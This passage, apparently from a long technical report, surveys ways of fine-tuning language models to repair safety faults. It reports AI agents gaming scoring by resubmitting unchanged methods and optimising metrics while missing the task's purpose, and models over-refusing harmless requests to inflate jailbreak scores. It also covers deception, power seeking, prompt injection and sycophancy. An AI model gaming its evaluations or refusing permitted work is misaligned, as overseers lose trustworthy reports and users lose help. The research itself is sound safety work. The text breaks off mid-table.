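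This comparison covers one fault in one small model, and larger models may learn more from examples in a prompt. Written instructions can also backfire. *Beacon* (2025) tested an instruction telling Llama 3.1 8B not to let a user's feelings sway its judgement, which had caused most of its sycophantic errors. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to 78.67%. Errors of this kind rose from 7.5% to 14.7% of all answers, and a new kind appeared.

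Prompting is quick to set up and easy to undo, but the model has to process the examples with every request. If each example has 500 tokens, 20 of them add 10,000 tokens. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so one pass through 2,000 training examples of the same length takes as much computation as processing the prompt examples for 300 requests, and thirty such training runs take as much as 9,000 requests. Storing and reusing the processed examples avoids most of the computation that prompting adds, and for a small product, prompting may take less computation than training even without this.

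### The settings that ruined Llama

To see whether A3 works on another model, the researchers repeated the sycophancy repair on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. When they reused the fixed recipe they had tuned for Qwen, Llama's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. Most questions in that test have ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to catastrophic forgetting. They don't say whether Llama had lost the knowledge or had only stopped giving answers in a form the test could score, as Llama 70B apparently did in the Egida experiments. Either way, the model was useless despite the 15% of general data in the recipe.

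A3's search found a data mix that avoided the collapse, but 85% of it had to be general data. With the remaining 15% for safety, the failure rate fell by only about 2 percentage points and the false positive rate by about 6. Llama became better at accepting valid corrections but remained nearly as sycophantic as before.

The researchers attribute the small gain to the small share of safety data, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Bianchi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to 20,000 general ones, about 2% of the mixture, and LLaMA 7B's answers still became much less harmful. Refusing a harmful request may be easier to learn than standing by a correct answer. LLaMA 7B was also a base model, so it learned to follow general instructions and to refuse harmful ones in the same run.

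Zhang and colleagues similarly advise developers to put safety data into the main post-training mixture instead of training a finished chat model further. They did not test this on Llama, but Bianchi's team and Meta had both mixed their data this way without a visible loss of ordinary ability.

### What a deployer can do with a finished model

Most deployers can't follow this advice. Meta published the base version of Llama 3.1 but not the data it used for post-training. An outside developer could build a new chat model from the base version and other data, but it would probably be weaker than Meta's.

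OLMo 3 is an exception because its post-training data is public. If its 2.1 million instruction examples average 500 tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 31 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate and cost roughly $60. To correct one fault this way, the developer would then also have to repeat the preference training and the reinforcement learning, and test the result as a new model.

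A deployer that has only the finished model can look for gentler fine-tuning settings and accept a partial repair, or use a prompt or a filter instead. It can also send the failing conversations to the model's maker, which can add them to the main training mixture for the next release. Every fine-tuning run needs a test of the model's ordinary abilities afterward, because the failure rate alone would not have revealed Llama's collapse.

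The Llama result also adds to the work of upkeep. A deployer that replaces Qwen with Llama can reuse the sycophancy queries but has to generate new general responses and repeat the search for settings.

### Whether one repair undoes another

A deployed model rarely has only one fault. Zhang and colleagues report each repair separately, and they don't give the sycophancy score of the model trained for political neutrality, or the neutrality score of the model trained against sycophancy. The two repairs could conflict, since a model trained to present several views on politics might start to waver when a user disputes a fact.

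*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) contains the most direct test of successive repairs. The researchers left Llama 2 7B's weights fixed and trained a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before every prompt. They trained it first to reduce toxic language, then to reduce gender bias and finally to refuse harmful requests.

| Training so far | Toxic output rate | Gender bias score | Harmful requests handled safely |
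|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
| Toxicity | 43% | 0.70 | – |
| Toxicity, bias | 58% | 0.03 | – |
| Toxicity, bias, refusal | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |

Each new repair worked, but by the end the model had lost about three quarters of the improvement from the first, even though the later training was also safety training. During the second stage, the researchers mixed in examples from the first, a technique known as replay. They call this the best compromise, yet the toxic output rate was 58% both with and without it.

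Keeping the repairs separate did not help. When the researchers froze each prefix and trained a new one for the next fault, the toxic output rate reached 93%. When they trained three prefixes separately and averaged them, the rate was 99%, and the model handled fewer harmful requests safely than it had with no training. These results come from one old model with very few trained parameters. LoRA has more capacity to store separate repairs, so they may interfere with each other less, but it can also drift when a developer keeps training the same added weights.

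A repair can also stop a model from answering harmless requests that resemble the original failure. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this for activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations without retraining it. For each observed failure, they generated 19 variants of the harmful prompt and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. On Llama 3.1 8B, one steering method raised the refusal rate for the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 97.1% to 70.8%, but its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, dropped by only 0.07 points.

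Fine-tuning may cause a different amount of damage, but the same kind of test would reveal it. Ten repairs could each leave a general knowledge score unchanged while worsening the model's responses to a different group of harmless requests. Canesse and colleagues leave for future work the question of how such damage accumulates.

Changes to a deployed product have also interacted badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

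These changes were general product improvements rather than safety repairs, but the same testing failure can affect both. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. Two days after completing the release, it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

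Training on all the repairs together may avoid some of this interference. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they reduced ten faults at once in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, although they did not compare this with making the repairs one after another. A developer who does this has to keep the data from every repair and retrain the original model on all of it each time a new fault turns up.

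The developer also has to rerun the tests for the older faults. Over ten repairs, testing only the newest fault each time takes ten test runs, while testing every fault repaired so far takes 55.

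## Automated search for fixes to ten kinds of failure

The A3 system of Zhang and colleagues searched for good settings within one training method. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents more freedom, letting them choose the loss, the data and how to produce it. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure separately and proposed 1,601 methods in all, so the experiment shows both how well automated tuning can work and how much a developer can trust the scores that guide it.

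### How the search works

Each search begins with four agents that survey the published research. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel on one failure. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper about the method before it has any results.
3. It submits its code to a monitoring model, which checks the code against the rules and the paper.
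4. It trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre GPU.
5. It sends the trained model to a separate program for scoring and posts the score where the other four agents can read it.

The search ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop improving. Agents may not train the model on test data, text they wrote themselves or the output of a larger model. They know which tests count and the untrained model's score on each, but they never see the test questions.

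The target models have 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve. A developer whose model has a known fault is in a similar position, but the results provide little evidence about models that already behave fairly well.

### Why improving one test is not enough

Three to five tests measure each failure. For each test, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model's result $b_i$ and a perfect result of 1 the trained model closes with its result $s_i$. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions:

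$$c_i = \frac{s_i - b_i}{1 - b_i}, \qquad \text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the untrained model scores 0.50 on each of two tests. Method A nearly solves the first test but barely affects the second, while method B moderately improves both.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 (90% of gap closed) | 0.51 (2%) | 46% | 13% |
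| Method B | 0.70 (40%) | 0.70 (40%) | 40% | 40% |

The geometric mean favours B by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary average would favour A. This is because multiplying by a fraction near zero makes the product small. If A had left the second test at 0.50 or made it worse, its score would have been zero.

The sycophancy search is a real example of this effect. Its best method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback and 33% on a test of personal advice, but its overall score was only 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% of the gap on the third test.

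### How much of the gap the agents closed

The table gives the best score for each failure among methods that passed a check on ordinary abilities.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5 2B | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it otherwise treats as false | Gemma 2 2B | 82% |
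| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5 2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | OLMo 3 7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an unnecessary advantage | Llama 3.2 3B | 41% |
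| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | OLMo 3 7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5 2B | 26% |

These percentages don't rank the failures by difficulty, because the tests, models and starting points differ. Some gains are also smaller than they sound. A model that starts at 50% and closes 26% of the gap to 100% ends at 63%.

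Most methods used small datasets, typically from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For most failures, the higher-scoring methods used no more data than the others. About three quarters of the methods trained the model partly on its own output, and 55% used matched pairs of examples, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user. To protect the model's other abilities, 63% added general data or a KL penalty.

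The winning method for deception combined several of these ideas. It first recorded Gemma's answers to neutral questions, then trained the model to give the same answers under pressure. In some examples, the model had to continue a passage that contained a planted claim, such as one about a country's capital. These examples came in matched pairs, one with a true claim and one with a false claim, so the model had to learn to correct only the false ones. A model trained only on false claims might learn to contradict everything it reads.

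The choice of loss can matter more than the data. In an experiment on sycophancy, the researchers restricted which methods and data the agents could use. With ordinary SFT, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap using freely constructed data and 6.0% using only public datasets. Allowing a KL term raised this to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when the agents could use any method. Such a term can train the model to make the same predictions under pressure that a frozen copy makes without it. The researchers tested each restriction only once, on one small model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, developers have reason to try another loss before paying for more examples.

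### Held-out tests, audits and larger models

For each failure, the researchers hid one test from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test in all ten cases. Some hidden tests were quite different from the visible ones. For prompt injection, the visible tests were text tasks and the hidden one involved an agent using tools. Others were closer, such as the power-seeking test, which used unseen games from the same collection. Every hidden test had to test for the same cause of failure as the visible ones. The deception tests cover lying under pressure, for example, so they don't show whether the model still lies when told to.

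As a second check, the researchers used Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits like the one in the blackmail experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, which rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For each failure, the researchers audited whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden test, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained model was safer than the untrained one in almost every case.

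For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking in three-turn conversations. These audits also showed that the visible scores can overstate how well a method repairs a failure.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
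| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For prompt injection, the winning method closed 79% of the gap on the visible tests and about 86% of the distance to a perfect audit score. For deception, the figures were 82% and about 28%. The two scales are not equivalent, but the trained model still averaged 5.7 out of 10 for dishonesty, so the problem is far from fixed.

For deception, the winner did no better in the audit than a method from the middle of the ranking. The visible tests may have stopped measuring anything the audit could detect, or a 2-billion-parameter model may not be able to improve much further. Chen and colleagues also note that, with so few methods audited, steady but slowing gains could look the same. The method near the bottom scored slightly above zero on the tests but made deception worse in the audit, so a small gain on a benchmark does not prove that a model is safer.

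Finally, the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, with the largest step from Llama 3.2 3B to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The gains on the hidden tests held, which is encouraging for upkeep. Each method is a program that can generate new training data from whichever model it is given, so a developer who changes models can run it again. But the published results for the larger models cover only safety, and in the A3 experiments, settings tuned for Qwen ruined Llama.

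### Optimising a single benchmark

To find out whether several tests were necessary, the researchers had one team work on prompt injection using only one test, Open Prompt Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests from the full set, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned only surface features of one benchmark. However, their graph appears to show the same method closing 69.4% of the gap on the hidden tool-use test, which they don't discuss. If so, the method carried over to one unfamiliar test and failed on two. It would also have passed the hidden test used in the main study, even though it made the model more vulnerable to another kind of prompt injection. A single held-out test is therefore weak protection, even when it looks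 very different from the training data.

A larger version of the experiment covered jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods for improving Phi-4-mini, with each team working on a different benchmark.

| Benchmark the team optimised | Gap closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

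The researchers then tested each team's winner on two safety scores and the share of harmless requests it answered, none of which the team had optimised. On average, these measures changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each case, one rose and two fell.

Agents working on a single benchmark could also score well by making the model refuse more requests. On StrongREJECT, the methods that failed a check for false refusals closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while passing the check required at least 58%.

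### What a search costs

An agent costs about $4 an hour in API charges, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960. Finding each winner took roughly 150 scored methods, although the reward hacking search took only 44. At half an hour each, 150 training runs take 75 GPU-hours, or about $150 at the price of $2 an hour used for the Egida models. An H200 may cost more, and scoring the models adds computing time.

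A search for one failure therefore costs a little over $1,000, while a person who spends the full eight hours on one proposal costs $1,200. The totals are similar even though the hourly rates differ by a factor of almost 40. Unlike the human proposal, the search produces a trained and tested model.

Much of the search may be unnecessary. Averaged over the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Since fixes in the middle of the ranking did nearly as well in the audits as those at the top, a developer could often stop early and spend the money saved on more tests.

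The price also excludes the work of preparing the tests. The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. With three to five visible tests and one hidden test, that makes 200 to 300 items per failure, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. They also required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on each test. Tests that are nearly solved or impossibly hard cannot guide a search, so someone has to find harder ones as models improve.

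### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 proposals from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human proposal.

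The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers had up to eight hours to describe a method but could not test and revise it, while the agents could do so about 150 times per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A person who saw such a result would normally adjust the method, as the agents did.

The agents' figure is also the highest of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would be about 10 points above the true value by chance. The real methods differed in quality, so the effect was probably smaller, but the score of a single proposal isn't inflated in this way.

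In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The first number is the average for the winners of several searches, while the second is the average for all six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues are more cautious and don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

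In a second experiment, the agents started from a human proposal. These 30 searches did about as well as 30 that started without one. For deception, the best human proposal and the winning automated method had the same main idea, which was to train the model on its own honest answers.

### Losses that the capability check missed

A method could win only if the trained model passed three tests of ordinary ability: 300 general knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's on at least one test.

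Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. All ten methods passed the check because, with 200 prompts, it can detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

Comparing intervals this way is lenient. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 150 of 200 prompts before training and in 128 afterwards, so its score falls from 75% to 64%. The first interval runs from about 69% to 81% and the second from about 57% to 71%. The model passes because they overlap slightly. A direct test of the difference between the two scores would have flagged any drop of more than about 9 points. To catch a drop of 3 points by comparing intervals, the researchers would have needed about 3,200 prompts.

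Scores fell in all ten cases, which is stronger evidence that training lowered them than any single drop. If training had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of ten falls would be about 1 in 1,000. Some cases share a starting model, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The full report says that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

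The other two tests showed less damage. General knowledge scores stayed level or improved in eight cases, while school mathematics scores fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking and by 5 after the repair for social bias.

The agents' paper on the winning deception method suggests a reason for the loss in instruction-following. A model that learns to ignore pressure added to a question may also learn to ignore other additions, such as a request to answer in three bullet points. The method included examples of following such requests, but deception is still one of the five cases with the largest drops. For a developer whose product depends on a fixed output format, a loss of 10 points could outweigh the benefit of the repair.

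### Ten failures at once in larger models

The main searches would not have detected when fixing one failure made another worse. In separate week-long runs, 12 agents therefore tuned GLM-4-32B and another 12 tuned Qwen2.5-72B, using Petri audits of ten kinds of failure. These differed partly from the failures in the main searches and included self-harm and child safety. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B.

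The ten goals rarely conflicted. Of the 340 versions of GLM that the researchers scored, 116 improved on all ten. The main conflict was between safety and helpfulness. Any version that refused measurably more often than the original model failed a separate check, which accounted for 69 of GLM's 73 rejections. The best rejected version scored 48 on overall safety, while the best version that passed scored 22. The rejected version closed 58% of the gap on self-harm and 65% on sycophancy, compared with 13% and 17% for the one that passed.

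The refusal check used the same adversarial conversations as the safety measurement, not a separate set of harmless requests. The false refusal rate in ordinary use is therefore unknown, even for the versions that passed.

These runs were much more expensive than the searches on small models. Each agent had eight H100 GPUs. If all 96 GPUs were busy for the whole week, one run used about 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $32,000 at $2 an hour. The agents cost about $8,000 more. For Qwen, the last 80 hours produced no better version.

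### 2,400 examples for a Claude checkpoint

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tuned an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. To keep each trial short, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and training on it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten kinds of failure. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

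Chen and colleagues compare this with two published post-training projects:

| Model | Alignment data | Relative to 2,400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 checkpoint | About 2,400 examples | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | About 300,000 preference pairs | 125 times |
| Llama 2-Chat | More than 1.4 million human comparisons | More than 580 times |

The comparison makes the small dataset look more effective than the experiment can establish. The checkpoint had already received supervised training that included data relevant to alignment, though not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training, so the 2,400 examples may have strengthened behaviour the model had partly learned. The Tülu and Llama data also had a broader purpose, since Meta collected many of its comparisons to make the model more helpful.

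The audit also favours the new dataset because Sonnet 5 used it to choose among more than 50 attempts, and the researchers report no separate held-out test for the chosen attempt. Anthropic's full training has to cover many situations outside the ten failures, including some that no one has a test for, so the researchers say the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

Anthropic's summary calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. If this refers to the number of examples, the production procedure would use more than 30 million, but neither the summary nor the full report shows the calculation. It seems fairer to conclude that a few thousand well-chosen examples can substantially reduce known, measurable faults in a model that has already had some alignment training. The Egida experiments and the advice conversations for Claude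 Sonnet 4 also produced large gains with datasets of about this size.

### Which faults this approach suits

The search depends on having several good tests of the fault. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic similarly concluded that the main bottleneck was designing tests that agents cannot overfit. A developer whose chatbot gives in to users can start from published sycophancy benchmarks. The pharmacy whose chatbot reveals prescriptions to people who claim to be nurses would first have to build several different tests and have people check them.

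Even then, a high score may not mean that a method does what the developer wanted. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three automated projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the agents often improved a metric in ways that missed the purpose of the task. The researchers also found the output hard to check, because each project produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. In the study of ten failures, a monitor found attempts to game the scoring in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported winner.

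Problems without a clear test are riskier to automate. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The only later training in the blackmail experiments also aimed at harmlessness.

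## What happens when a safety-tuned model is trained again

Later training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Suppose the pharmacy repairs its chatbot so that it no longer reveals prescriptions, then trains it on a few thousand questions about stock and opening hours. Nothing in the new data trains the model to reveal prescriptions, but the training changes the weights that the repair depends on.

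In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions. Both models then gave more harmful responses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They removed any questions about safety from the two collections, then trained each model five times on each collection. Harmful responses increased substantially in every case. The paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to their base versions, so the models tested may have had little safety training to lose.

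### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025) proposes that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Even a base model will usually continue a refusal if the response already starts with "I cannot". Training can therefore reach a low failure rate by changing how responses begin, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

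Safety that depends on how a response opens is fragile. In an invented example, a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and complies with the other 2%. Its owner then trains it on mathematics problems whose solutions start without preamble. If this lowers the probability of opening with a refusal to 70%, the failure rate rises to 30%, although the model may still be able to recognise harmful requests. A model may be especially vulnerable if every response in its safety dataset starts with the same apology, because it learns little beyond that opening.

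Fraser and colleagues also tested whether the content of the new answers matters. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but had Llama 3.2 1B write the answers, then trained the same model on those answers. Harmful responses were much less common than after training on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, the model was slightly safer after one pass through the data, but ended up slightly less safe than at the start. The damage therefore comes mostly from learning unfamiliar answers, and much less from fine-tuning itself. Self-written data had also protected reasoning ability during safety training.

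### Treating safety as an earlier task

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated the problem as one of continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. For the first task, safety, they trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it on one of three ordinary tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming exercises. They used LoRA for all the training.

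The researchers compared ordinary SFT with six methods for remembering the first task. Three of these keep a small store of old examples, which two of them use for replay. The store held 250 safety examples for mathematics and film reviews, and 500 for programming. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the safe model's logits, the raw scores it gave to every possible next token. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

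where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits on a stored example, $z$ are the stored ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A written refusal shows only which token came next, whereas the logits also record how likely the model considered the alternatives. This takes some storage. If the 250 responses have 200 tokens each, Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 1.6 billion scores, or 3.2 gigabytes at two bytes each.

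Refresh learning also replays stored examples, but it makes the model forget a little before each update so that it doesn't just memorise them. A-GEM uses stored examples only to check each update. For example, the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest, might be (3, −2) for the new task and (0, 1) for the stored safety examples. Training moves against the task gradient, which here would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part and uses (3, 0). This protects safety only on the stored examples, and only when the steps are small.

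Regularization adds a penalty for changing the model and needs no replay. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is a weight's value after safety training, and $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for safety. If one weight has an $F_i$ 100 times as large as another's, the penalty for the same change is 100 times as large. Learning without forgetting (LwF) lets the weights change but penalises changes in the model's final internal vectors for the new task's examples. The KL term in the political training worked similarly.

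Model merging combines versions of the model after training has finished. For each weight, the method tested here, MagMax, keeps the largest change from the base model among those versions. If a weight was 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after safety training and 0.49 after the new task, MagMax keeps the change of +0.03 and then applies an overall scaling factor.

### What the six methods preserved

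The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over three test sets, followed by accuracy on the new task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |
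| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |

The three methods that store safety examples kept the failure rate below 2% on every task. Alssum and colleagues write that DER and A-GEM reduce accuracy by less than 2 points, but in mathematics the losses were 2.8 and 2.2 points. Neither loss is certain, because the margin of error with 500 test problems is nearly 4 points. The programming test has only 164 problems, of which DER's model solved 31, compared with 34 after ordinary SFT. Refresh learning lost 8 points on film reviews, and EWC's model solved only 14 programming problems. Both of these losses are too large to be chance.

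The obvious alternative to DER is to mix safety examples into the new data, as Bianchi and colleagues did. The researchers who tested DER didn't try this with purely harmless data. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the failure rate was 5.8% with plain mixing and 2.3% with DER. With 50 stored examples instead of 250, DER's failure rate was still only 3.5%.

The tests for false refusals also cover only runs with some harmful data. After mathematics training, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless borderline prompts, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary SFT, so DER's low failure rate does not show that it preserved the original balance between refusing and helping. LwF's lower refusal rate is a point in its favour, but the paper prints the same LwF results for mathematics and film reviews with and without harmful data, which may be a copying error.

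Deployers rarely have the data that a model's maker used for safety training. They could build a substitute store by running the released model on harmful prompts before updating it and saving its refusals and logits. Alssum and colleagues did not test this, since they built their store from the safety training data itself.

### Leaving out the most disruptive task examples

A developer can also change which ordinary examples the model learns from. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on that example changes the model's weights. They trained two chat models on 3,000 Dolly examples selected in different ways. Examples with the largest gradients raised Qwen 2.5 7B's failure rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with gradients closest to the median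 size raised it to 5.8%.

Many of the high-gradient examples had very short target answers, such as a category or a single fact, where the chat model would have written a longer explanation. The experiment on self-written answers also linked the damage to responses unlike the model's own.

The main experiment trained each model on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. For each batch, the method discards examples with unusually high or low losses, calculates gradients for the rest, and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. Training on a random sample shows how much of any benefit comes from using less data. The table gives the failure rate on AdvBench and the average task score, both averaged over the stages of training.

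| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random sample | Moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% / 59.1 | 31.1% / 58.9 | 10.2% / 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% / 46.5 | 31.9% / 46.8 | 18.3% / 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% / 54.2 | 11.8% / 55.0 | 6.0% / 58.1 |

Selecting examples by gradient reduced the failure rate much more than selecting them at random, with almost no loss of task performance. Limiting the size of large gradients hardly helped, and Qwen 2.5 still gave harmful answers to 31.2% of the requests. Compared with choosing examples with moderate gradients, choosing those with the smallest gradients made the model safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

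The results behind these averages varied widely between stages. For Llama, the average was 18.3% with a standard deviation of 17.3 points, so a developer could still end up with a much less safe model after one of the updates. The method adds 51% to the computation, which matters little for a small model that costs a few dollars to train. A greater problem is that the product may need the examples that the method discards. If the pharmacy wants its chatbot to answer stock questions with only a product code, it cannot leave out every example with that format.

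Bach and colleagues also tested two penalties for changing the model. A KL penalty barely improved Qwen 2.5's failure rate, which was 33.5%. EWC lowered the rate to 17.4% on Qwen 2.5 but only to 40.2% on Llama. LwF, which is related to the KL penalty, had worked well in the other study, but the two teams used different tasks and penalties. A developer would therefore need to test the strength of this kind of protection before relying on it.

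### Which safety examples to mix in

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked which safety examples give the most protection when a developer can add only a few. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a selection from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset. A classifier sorted the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In tests with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests gave the most protection.

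The team therefore selected only such refusals and balanced them across categories of harm. The table gives the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts that includes jailbreaks. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
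| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped most with small datasets, but 250 random examples protected better than 150 selected ones. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 to $1.55 per red-teaming example, the extra 100 would cost $130 to $155. Selection is therefore worthwhile mainly when examples are expensive or when false refusals, which rose as the researchers added safety data, are a concern. The main experiment doesn't clearly measure forgetting because it appears to have used a base model. But the same selection method also gave lower harmfulness scores than random selection on the chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

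The quality of the safety dataset can matter more than how examples are selected from it. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. The table shows the average failure rate after training.

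| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
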